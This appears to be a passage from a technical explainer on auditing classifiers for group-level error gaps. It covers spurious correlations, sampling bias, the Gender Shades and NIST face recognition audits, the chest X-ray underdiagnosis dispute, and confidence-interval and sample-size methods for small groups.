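Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, examined this behaviour in image classifiers. They used two datasets in which a shortcut gives the right label for most pictures. One contains celebrity portraits labelled blond or not blond, and few of them show blond men. In the other, called Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background usually indicates the label. The researchers trained models of increasing size and gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss.

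On the portraits, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. Large networks made no training errors, but their worst-group error on the test set exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group test error was 26.6% among models too small to fit every training example and 42.4% among models large enough to do so. On both datasets, the larger models had lower average test error.

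Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution leaves the fewest exceptions to memorise. In their artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, the shortcut gave the wrong label for 10%, so a model that used it would have about 300 exceptions to memorise. The features that truly determined the label were noisy, and a rule that averaged them would be wrong about 16% of the time, leaving about 480 exceptions. If the shortcut failed for half of the examples, it would leave 1,500 exceptions. In that balanced case, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models no longer did worse on the worst group.

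*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that on Waterbirds, training and test accuracy were close for the majority groups but far apart for the minority groups. Interfering with a small set of neurons substantially reduced accuracy on minority training examples but barely changed it for the majority, as one would expect if those neurons stored individual examples.

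Both papers define their minority groups partly by label, as do most of the experiments on training time, so the effect is probably weaker for a group defined without the label, such as an age band.

### A small sample and an underrepresented group

A group can have few examples because the whole sample is small or because the sample contains too few of its members in particular. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, tested the two cases separately. They measured disparity $D$, the difference between two groups' rates on a chosen measure such as the false-alarm rate. Sample size bias is the change in disparity that comes from training on only $m$ examples:

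$$\text{SSB}(m) = D(m) - D(\infty)$$

In practice, they used the largest available training set in place of an infinite one. Underrepresentation bias compares a sample of $m_1$ members of one group and $m_0$ of the other with a sample of the same total size in the population's proportions:

$$\text{URB}(m_0, m_1) = D\!\left(\tfrac{m_1}{m_0}\right) - D(\text{population ratio})$$

The experiments used benchmark datasets that included US census records, Dutch census records and COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending. To study sample size, the researchers drew 30 samples at each size and trained a separate model on each sample. For COMPAS, the sizes ranged from 10 to 2,000 examples. To study underrepresentation, they fixed the sample size at 1,000 and varied one group's share from under 1% to about 99%, again with 30 samples per setting. They also made versions of the data with chosen base rates.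 In the most unequal version of the US census data, 90% of men and 10% of women had a positive label.

With the original data, sample size bias was, as expected, large for small training sets and shrank as the sets grew. Underrepresentation bias, also as expected, increased as the groups' shares of the training data moved away from their population shares. Disparities in the missed-case and false-alarm rates changed much more than disparities in overall error.

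In the most unequal data, however, smaller samples produced less disparity, and so did severe underrepresentation. In one comparison, the measured disparity differed from its large-sample value by as much as 0.38. When both groups had similar base rates, underrepresentation increased disparity, and sample size made almost no difference.

This happened because sex contributed little to the models' predictions in small samples and more as the samples grew. If 90% of men and 10% of women are positive, a classifier that labels all men positive and all women negative is 90% accurate for each sex, but it misses every positive woman and no positive man. A classifier that guesses at random misses the same share of positive cases in each sex but is only 50% accurate. A low disparity from a small sample may therefore mean only that the model has learned little.

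The same reasoning explains what Zhioua and colleagues found when they trained models on Dutch census records of 100 men and between 2 and 100 women. Adding women at random increased the disparity on almost every measure, but adding only women with positive labels reduced it.

### Counting by group and label

How much a classifier can learn about a group's positives depends mostly on how many of them are in the sample. If 10% of each group has a disease, a minority with 500 members in the sample supplies 50 positives and 450 negatives, while a majority with 9,500 supplies 950 positives. The minority's 450 negatives are enough for the classifier to learn what healthy members look like, but its 50 positives may not include every form of the disease. A form that accounts for 4% of cases has a 13% chance of being missing from 50 random positives, but would appear about 38 times among 950.

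A shortage of positives mainly leads to missed cases. When the evidence is weak, the rule that minimizes expected errors chooses the more common label, which is negative. The classifier also tends to label a form of the disease negative if it never appears in the sample, because the nearest examples are usually healthy people. If negatives are scarce, both effects reverse and cause false alarms. For example, if a hospital refers only patients it strongly suspects of having pneumonia, 90% of them might have it. Only 50 of 500 such patients would then be healthy, and the classifier would tend to call healthy patients from that hospital sick.

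### Rare classes in 26 datasets

The best-known early measurements concern rare classes across whole datasets, without regard to groups. In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2003) trained decision trees on 26 datasets with two classes. The rarer class, which they called positive, made up between 3.9% and 49.9% of each dataset. On average, the trees misclassified 41.4% of test examples from the rarer class (the missed-case rate) and 10.1% of those from the more common class (the false-alarm rate). The error rate was higher for the rarer class in all 26 datasets. The rarer class made up about a quarter of the examples on average but accounted for 57% of the errors.

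Weiss and Provost give two reasons for the missed cases. When positives are rare, algorithms that maximise accuracy tend to miss positives rather than raise false alarms. The tree may also have no branch for some varieties of the rarer class.

Positive predictions were also wrong more often than negative ones, 33.9% of the time compared with 13.8%. This is partly because positive cases were rarer. If 1% of cases are positive and a classifier labels cases at random, 99% of its positive predictions are wrong. Positive predictions were also based on fewer training examples. A final branch of the tree that gave a positive label covered 8.8 examples on average, compared with 27.4 for a negative one. In *The Effect of Small Disjuncts and Class Distribution on Decision Tree Learning*, Weiss (2003) studied such branches in 30 datasets and found that those covering few examples were extremely error-prone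 and often caused most of a classifier's errors.

More data would reduce errors from missing varieties and branches with few examples, but the classifier would still prefer the more common label in uncertain cases. Three of the datasets, with fairly similar class shares, illustrate the difference. The last column is calculated from each dataset's size and the researchers' sampling method.

| Dataset | Share of rarer class | Missed-case rate | False-alarm rate | Positives in training, about |
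|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar flares | 15.7% | 78.9% | 8.1% | 26 |
| Forest cover | 14.8% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 9,500 |
| Business or home phone lines | 18.2% | 44.6% | 5.5% | 16,200 |

The first two rows suggest that the count matters more than the share. But the phone-line classifier missed almost half of the positives despite having the most examples of them, probably because its features did not separate the classes well. So a high missed-case rate alone does not show that the sample was too small. One way to check is to retrain on increasingly large samples and see whether the rate falls.

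A shortage of examples is more serious when there are many features. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses two standard types of linear classifier when the number of features is large relative to the number of examples. It shows that the number of features itself distorts the scores these classifiers give to training examples, and uses this distortion to explain why overfitting harms the rarer class more.

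### Science answers by English learners

Two studies of automated scoring show why looking only at a group's size can be misleading. Both used short answers that 13- and 14-year-olds wrote for the California Science Test. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and students still learning English wrote about 15% of the answers.

In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model BERT to score answers to 21 questions. For each question, they built four training sets of equal size: only English language learners, only other students, a natural mix and a balanced mix. The four models did not differ significantly in accuracy on questions with about 30,000 or 1,000 learner answers. They did on questions with about 200, where median accuracy was 54% for the model trained only on learners and 76%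 for the model trained on the balanced mix. Most of the test answers, however, came from other students.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the models changed the gap in average score between learners and other students. They found no significant change for questions with 1,000 or more learner answers. But only five questions had about that many, and with five pairs of results their statistical test cannot reach the usual 5% significance level, however consistent the differences are. Average scores can also hide errors at the top of the scale, where there are few learners.

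Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, found that across the test's questions, a median of 3.76% of learners' answers earned the top score of 2, and that these made up less than 1% of all answers. In about 60% of the questions with fewer answers, which had around 200 from learners each, ten or fewer learners had the top score. That is too few to train or test on, so the researchers simulated the shortage with five questions that had about 200,000 answers each. They trained BERT on 1% of the training data, which left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring learner answers per question, but kept the full test sets. They repeated each experiment ten times.

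Their measure of harm, called bias amplification, is the gap between other students' and learners' top-score rates in the model's predictions, minus the same gap in the human scores. Missed cases lower a group's predicted top-score rate and false alarms raise it. With $b$, $m$ and $a$ again standing for a group's base rate, missed-case rate and false-alarm rate, the predicted rate minus the true one is

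$$(1-b)\,a - b\,m$$

Bias amplification is this quantity for other students minus the same quantity for learners. It is positive if the model misses more of the learners' top answers or gives other students more undeserved top scores.

The amplification was statistically significant for all five questions, ranging from 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points, and widened the existing gap by 3.4% to 9.0%. The figures look small partly because so few learners earn the top score of 2. At a base rate of 3.76%, a model that missed 60% of the top-scoring learners would lower the group's predicted top-score rate by only 2.3 points. But Wang and colleagues report only the total amplification, so it is unclear how much came from missed learners and how much from undeserved top scores for other students.

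They then added 20 top-scoring learner answers to each training set in several ways. Some were copies of answers already in the set, some were real answers from the unused data, and some were synthetic. They made the synthetic ones by having OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite other students' top answers in the style of learners. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

| Question | Nothing added | 20 copies | 20 real answers | 20 synthetic answers |
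|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

Copies repeat the wording of answers the model has already seen, so they give those answers more weight but add no information about how other learners write a good answer. They clearly helped only on question 3. Real answers clearly reduced the amplification on questions 1 to 3, barely changed it on question 5 and slightly increased it on question 4. The reductions are what one would expect if the shortage was a cause. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.4 to 1.3 points, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

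## Measuring error rates group by group

A developer who suspects that a classifier works badly for a minority group can test it on labelled cases and count the errors separately for each group. The technical name for this group-by-group evaluation is disaggregated evaluation. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. choose the groups, based on who will be affected and how;
2. obtain a group label for every test case;
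3. build a test set, separate from the training data, with enough members of each group;
4. choose the error rate that matches the harm;
5. report the counts along with the rates.

### A worked audit

Suppose a classifier screens people for a disease. The test set has 2,000 people, of whom 200 belong to a minority group, and 20% of each group have the disease.

| Group | People | Sick | Missed | Missed-case rate | Healthy | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
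|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,800 | 360 | 36 | 10% | 1,440 | 72 | 5% | 94.0% |
| Minority | 200 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 160 | 8 | 5% | 88.0% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 400 | 52 | 13% | 1,600 | 80 | 5% | 93.4% |

The classifier misses 10% of sick people in the majority and 40% in the minority. The overall accuracy of 93.4% doesn't reveal this gap, and even the two groups' accuracies are fairly close. Only a fifth of each group is sick, so the 30-point gap in the missed-case rate adds just 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to the minority's error rate.

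If the classifier missed only 10% of the sick members of the minority group, it would miss 4 of them instead of 16, and overall accuracy would rise from 93.4% to 94.0%. A developer who compares models by overall accuracy could easily dismiss a difference that small.

A negative result is also less reliable for people in the minority. Of the 168 who receive one, 16 are sick (9.5%), compared with 36 of 1,404 in the majority (2.6%).

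The minority group has 200 members in the test set, but its missed-case rate is based only on the 40 who are sick. Each missed case adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate. An auditor should therefore report "16 of 40" as well as "40%", with a confidence interval.

### Groups and group labels

The choice of groups depends on how the classifier could fail. Accent and age affect how a voice sounds, so they matter for speech software. For medical images, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) also recommend comparing groups defined by technical properties, such as the recording device. Subgroups need checking too, because errors may be concentrated in one of them. There are usually too many to test them all, so *meval*, their statistical toolbox for such audits, lets users set a minimum subgroup size and a maximum number of attributes to combine.

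Group labels can come from the people themselves, from records, from annotators or from a proxy such as country of birth. Mistakes in these labels tend to make the gap between groups look smaller. If a quarter of the people recorded as minority members in the worked audit belonged to the majority, the minority's measured missed-case rate would be about 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%, instead of 40%.

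Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the data and labels used for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases.

EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex or age. The EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and extending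 this permission to other AI systems, so developers should check the current consolidated text.

### Building the test set

A test set chosen at random from the collected data has the same mix of groups as the training sample. If the worked audit had used only 200 people in that mix, about 20 would have been minority members, and four of those would have been sick. A classifier that misses 40% of sick minority members would still find all four in $0.6^4$, or about 13%, of such test sets. If it did miss any of them, its overall accuracy would barely change.

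Enlarging the random sample is inefficient. Only 2% of the people in this example are both sick and in the minority, so an auditor who wanted 200 of them would need a random sample of about 10,000 people. If the auditor sampled only from the minority, about 1,000 people would be enough.

Auditors can save more effort by also selecting cases by their true label. To compare five racial groups on 11 labels for chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen drew 35 positive examples of each label from each group, or all the available examples if there were fewer than 35. Their test set had only 1,757 X-rays.

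Selecting cases by label distorts accuracy but not the missed-case or false-alarm rate, provided the auditor picks at random from the group's positives and from its negatives. With 100 sick and 100 healthy minority members, the classifier in the worked audit would have an error of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%, or 22.5%, instead of 12%. To estimate the error in use, the auditor must weight the two rates by the group's true base rate, and then weight the groups by their population shares.

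The test cases must also be new to the classifier. Sutariya and Petersen made sure that no patient had X-rays in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a network could classify test images correctly because it had memorised the patient, which could inflate the measured accuracy, particularly for small groups.

Even a separate test set can leave out the same groups as the training sample if both come from the same source, such as one hospital's X-ray archive.

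### Matching the error rate to the harm

In face recognition, which error does more harm depends on the use. A missed case is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false alarm is a match between photographs of two different people. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's face recognition tests, compares uses such as boarding an aircraft and searching a stadium for people on a watchlist. At the aircraft gate, a missed match means a traveller has to show a paper boarding pass. At the stadium, a false match can lead to action against an innocent bystander. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, as of March 2026.

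A system may also have several components, and equal error rates in one do not guarantee equal error rates in the final decision. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) is a pilot study of software that looks for signs of cognitive decline in speech. The transcription programs had similar word error rates for monolingual and multilingual speakers in the UK, with no statistically significant difference. But an audit of the transcripts alone would have missed that the classifiers raised more false alarms for healthy multilingual speakers and more often overestimated the severity of decline in people with a South Yorkshire accent.

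The same difficulty arises with speech models that answer spoken questions. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), 88% of comparisons between accents ended in a tie on how respectful the answers were, but helpfulness ratings differed. For one model, LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness rating was 0.59 points higher for a Southern British accent than for an Eastern European one. However, when an AI judge picked the best and worst answers from sets, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. The evidence for an accent gap therefore depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

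Repeating an audit with different recordings helps check its results. *VIBE* (2026) first measured accent bias in speech models with recordings of many people reading the same paragraph, then used a smaller set of 24 speakers who read more varied sentences and had different first languages. The models' ranking from most to least biased was similar in both sets (a correlation of 0.76), and requests for advice again produced the largest differences, so the pattern is less likely to be due to one text or one selection of accents.

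### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ that labels faces as female or male. Existing test collections contained few women with darker skin. In IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, they made up 4.4% of the people, while men with lighter skin made up 59.4%.

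Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries whose parliaments had a high proportion of women. They grouped people by skin type because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many skin tones. Skin type was also a plausible cause of errors, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin better. Three annotators labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist assigned the final skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection.

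The table gives the share of faces that each product mislabelled in the spring of 2017.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The Face++ results show why auditors need to examine subgroups. The product did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, even though its overall error rate was 16.5% for people with darker skin and 4.7% for people with lighter skin.

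The overall error rates also depended heavily on the mix of people in the collection. With the same error rates for each of the four subgroups but IJB-A's mix of people, IBM's overall error would have been about 5.1% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

Photographs from some African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison for the 437 South African members, whose photographs were more consistent. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. No other subgroup had an error rate above 5.7%, although the sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

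The auditors did not see the training data, and the companies' documentation did not describe it. The audit therefore showed that error rates differed between groups, but not that a shortage of training examples caused the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training data.

They sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. By the time of a follow-up audit that August, all three had released new versions. On the same photographs, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest subgroup error rates had narrowed from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

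The follow-up also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. The contrast with the first three companies suggests that public naming pressured them to improve. But there were no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos, so we cannot tell how much companies would have improved without being named. We also cannot tell from these results whether the three companies added training examples or changed something else.

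### Face recognition in the latest NIST tests

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a different task from labelling a face as female or male. In 2019 NIST found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested had different error rates for different groups. In the December 2025 edition of its guide, NIST describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says their error rates generally still differ between groups. These differences are much larger for false matches than for missed matches. False matches are generally more common for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and the very young, though there are exceptions.

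In the tests behind these results, NIST searches for people in a database of about 350,000 others born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. It uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. For each algorithm, NIST sets the similarity score required for a match so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database wrongly return a match.

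In NIST's most extreme example, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. Because algorithms differ this much, a buyer needs results for the particular product.

Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the database contains 94,115 East Asian women but 27,994 Eastern European women, and each additional entry is another chance of a false match. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that region in the database leaves about a 60-fold difference.

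A group can have more false matches even if it has fewer people in the database. NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If the algorithm wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, a search for a woman who is not in the database produces 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for a man who is not in it produces 0.008.

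In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, NIST scientist Grother (2026) reported broad gains in accuracy but listed demographic differences among the caveats. With the same threshold for everyone, one algorithm mistook two different men aged 20 to 35 for the same person at rates between about 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 1,550 pairs, depending on where the men were born.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links the two kinds of error to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, which can suffer if the lighting is too weak for dark skin or nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall person. False matches can differ between groups even when the photos are good, and one possible reason is that a group is underrepresented in the training images. More training data is therefore more likely to narrow a gap in false matches than to prevent missed matches caused by bad lighting. But NIST tests the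 algorithms as black boxes, so its results cannot confirm the cause of a particular product's errors.

### Gaps that the best possible rule would leave

Error rates can also differ between groups when nothing is wrong with the classifier or its training sample. Suppose the result of a blood test is either high or low. In both groups, 80% of people with a high result have the disease, and so do 10% of people with a low result. The rule with the fewest errors in both groups is then to label high results positive and low results negative. But half of the majority has a high result, compared with a tenth of the minority. The table gives the outcome for 1,000 people from each group.

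| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, high result | 400 | 80 |
| Sick, low result (missed) | 50 | 90 |
| Healthy, high result (false alarm) | 100 | 20 |
| Healthy, low result | 450 | 810 |
| Missed-case rate | 11% | 53% |
| False-alarm rate | 18% | 2% |
| Error rate | 15% | 11% |

The minority has a far higher missed-case rate because most of its sick members have a low result. This error is irreducible, so more training examples would not help. The minority's overall error is lower than the majority's, so which group appears worse off depends on which error rate is used.

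In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) proved that even a model that predicts each person's risk as well as the features allow will usually have unequal error rates across groups that differ in their features or base rates. Equal error rates are therefore an unreliable sign of a good model, even with unlimited and representative data.

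They recommend adding a weighted comparison, which checks whether a group's error rate is unusual for people with its features. Each person $i$ in the test set gets a weight $w_i$ equal to the probability that someone with the same features belongs to group $g$. The auditor then subtracts the weighted error of the whole population from the group's own error:

$$T_g = e_g - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

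Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong about person $i$ and 0 if it is right. For the missed-case rate, the sums include only people who are truly positive.

Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the population in the blood-test example. The chance of belonging to the minority is then 2.2% for people with a high result and 16.7% for people with a low result. When people are weighted by these chances, a tenth of the weighted population has a high result, just as in the minority. The weighted population's missed-case rate is 53%, so $T_g$ is zero and the difference in test results explains the whole gap.

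An auditor can also match people on their true label instead of their features. For a classifier that does not use group membership, the analysis by Pfohl and colleagues leads to these rules:

| What is the same in both groups | What to match to remove the gap |
|---|---|
| The risk for people with the same features | Features |
| The features of positives, and the features of negatives | True labels |
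| Neither | Neither kind of matching is enough in general |

The groups in the middle row differ only in their base rates. They have equal missed-case rates and equal false-alarm rates, but their overall error rates can differ. The bottom row includes the situation that produces shared-rule error.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the comparison on US census data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. Differences in features explained much of the gap between groups when the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it was to predict whether someone had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, as expected if people with the same features but from different groups have different chances of being covered.

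A weighted comparison can miss the problem an unrepresentative sample causes. Suppose the blood test has a third result, "medium", which means a 70% risk of disease and is common in the minority but rare in the majority. Because the training sample has few minority members, it contains few medium results, and the classifier wrongly learns to label them negative. It makes the same mistake for majority members. After weighting, the two error rates match and $T_g$ is zero, although more minority examples could correct the rule. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this limitation and advise using weighted comparisons alongside ordinary error rates.

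### The dispute over missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such gaps in medical imaging. In a *Nature Medicine* paper on underdiagnosis by AI, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on large public collections of chest X-rays. They measured how often the classifiers missed disease of any kind by labelling a sick patient's image "no finding". This rate was consistently higher for groups that the healthcare system has served poorly, and higher still for some subgroups, such as Hispanic women. The researchers concluded that such software could worsen existing inequalities in care.

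Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that the experiment could not establish this. The data had been split at random, so the test set had the same biases as the training set. Without knowing those biases, nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the classifier. The groups might differ in their features or base rates, as in the examples above, or some of their labels might be wrong.

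Wrong labels could make a group's measured error rate too low or too high. Suppose radiologists overlook disease more often in one group and record those patients as healthy. A classifier that copies the radiologists perfectly will have a missed-case rate of zero on a test set they labeled, although it overlooks as many sick patients as they do. If the radiologists instead wrongly record disease in healthy patients, a classifier that correctly labels those patients "no finding" will appear to miss cases.

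Sutariya and Petersen later re-examined one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR, using their specially built test set. They again found a statistically significant gap between racial groups in how often the classifier gave sick patients the "no finding" label. The area under the ROC curve, however, did not differ significantly between the groups. For this label, the area is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "no finding" score to a randomly chosen patient without disease than to one with disease. It does not depend on the base rate or on where the developer sets the threshold.

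The curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the same threshold fell at different points on them, giving each group a different balance of missed cases and false alarms. This suggests that the gap arose mainly from where the threshold fell in each group, rather than from a weaker ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A shortage of training examples is therefore a less likely explanation, although a test set of this size could miss a small difference in that ability. Some groups still had more missed cases at the shared threshold, and a wrong all-clear harms the patient whatever the cause. Both studies relied on labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, so neither can show whether the radiologists had overlooked disease more often in some groups.

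## Judging groups with very few members

When a group is small, the classifier has few examples from which to learn the group's pattern, and the test set usually has few members on whom to check the result. In the worked audit, the classifier missed 16 of the minority's 40 sick members, a rate of 40%. With a different 40 sick members, it could easily have missed 13 or 19. Before acting on a gap between groups, an auditor has to work out how much of it could be due to chance.

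### The uncertainty of a measured rate

Auditors express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. Over many repeated samples, the method for a 95% interval should produce a range that contains the true rate 95% of the time. The simplest version, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For a measured missed-case rate $m$ among $n_+$ positives, it is

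$$m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n_+}}$$

For 16 missed cases out of 40, this gives 25% to 55%. The formula is unreliable when the counts are very small. If a group has eight sick members in the test set and the classifier misses none of them, $m$ is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though eight cases are too few to show that the classifier never misses anyone. The exact two-sided 95% interval is 0% to 37%, because with a true missed-case rate of $r$, the chance of missing none of the eight is $(1-r)^8$, which stays above 2.5% until $r$ reaches about 37%.

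The Wilson interval is a common compromise. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. The standard error is calculated from that possible true rate instead of the measured one, so the interval's width is never zero. For the minority's 16 of 40, the interval runs from 26% to 55%, and for the majority's 36 of 360, from 7.3% to 13.5%. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses Wilson intervals for rates, as does *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) concerns disagreement between similarly accurate models. In its simulations, 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 95.6% of the time for subgroups of 200 but only 91.4% for subgroups of 10.

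All these formulas assume that the test cases are independent, which is false if one person supplies several of them. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) re-examined 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers that had been used to test speech recognition software. They found strong evidence that race and sex together affected the error rate beyond the sum of their separate effects when they treated the recordings as independent, but this evidence disappeared when they first averaged over each speaker's recordings. An auditor should therefore count people as well as records.

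Some auditors set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) required at least 100 test records per group, plus 30 positives and 30 negatives for comparisons of error rates. One such comparison was still based on 43 hospital readmissions among 38 patients in one racial group and 31 among 24 patients in another. The study also ran the same models under different numerical settings to see whether the audit's pass-or-fail verdicts would change. Six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark changed, compared with none of the other 43.

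### Power and sample size

An auditor can calculate in advance how many test cases a comparison needs. The number depends partly on the significance level, which is the risk of reporting a difference when there is none and is usually set at 5%. It also depends on power, the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size if one exists. Auditors often aim for 80% power.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of people $n$ to test:

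$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{(d-d_0)^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{q}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{1-q}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect, $d_0$ is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate (often zero), and $q$ is the fraction of the test cases from the first group. The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ come from the normal distribution. At the 5% level with 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. For missed-case rates, the variance in each group is

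$$\sigma_g^2 = \frac{m_g(1-m_g)}{b_g}$$

where $m_g$ is the group's missed-case rate and $b_g$ its base rate. Dividing by the base rate accounts for the healthy people, who provide no information about missed cases.

Suppose an auditor wants to tell a missed-case rate of 10% from one of 15%, and a fifth of each group is sick. The variances are 0.09/0.2 = 0.45 and 0.1275/0.2 = 0.6375. With equal numbers from each group,

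$$n = \frac{7.85}{0.05^2}\left(\frac{0.45}{0.5}+\frac{0.6375}{0.5}\right) \approx 6{,}830$$

That is about 3,415 members of each group, of whom 683 are sick. The table gives the numbers for other gaps, with the same 10% rate in the majority and 20% base rate.

| Minority's true missed-case rate | Positives needed per group | Members needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3,840 | 19,200 |
| 15% | 683 | 3,415 |
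| 20% | 197 | 985 |
| 30% | 59 | 295 |
| 40% | 29 | 145 |

The worked audit had 40 positives from the minority and 360 from the majority, which is enough to detect a gap of 30 points. But if the minority's true rate had been 20%, twice the majority's, a test at the 5% level would have found the difference only about a third of the time. With a true rate of 15%, the test would have found the difference about 14% of the time.

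Singh and colleagues applied the formula to a model that predicts income from US census survey data. The model missed 21% of white high earners and 32% of Black high earners, and detecting a gap of that size would take 1,379 people. Detecting the 3-point gap in false-alarm rates would take 6,540. Among people the model labelled as low earners, the share who really were low earners differed between the groups by only 0.3 points, and detecting that difference would take 846,671 people.

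### Dividing a fixed test budget

If the auditor can afford only a certain number of test cases, the formula also shows how to divide them. The required total is lowest when each group's share of the test cases is proportional to its standard deviation $\sigma_g$, so that

$$q = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the 10% and 15% example, the standard deviations are 0.67 and 0.80, so the best division gives the minority 54% of the test cases. The calculation does not use the groups' population shares. Splitting the worked audit's 2,000 people into 913 majority members and 1,087 minority members would raise the power to detect this 5-point gap from 14% to 33%. Random sampling, with nine majority members for every minority member, would require about 21,600 people for 80% power.

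The best split of test cases between the groups moves further from even when the base rates differ. If only 5% of the minority were sick, the minority should supply about 70% of the test cases, because each member would be less likely to be a positive case. The rule requires rough estimates of the error rates before the audit starts, which Singh and colleagues suggest taking from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

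### What a non-significant result means

Finding no significant difference is not evidence that the classifier treats the groups equally. Suppose the classifier in the worked audit had missed 5 of the minority's 40 sick members, or 12.5%, compared with 10% in the majority. The 2.5-point gap would not be significant. But its 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to +13 points, so the data would also be compatible with a minority missed-case rate more than twice the majority's.

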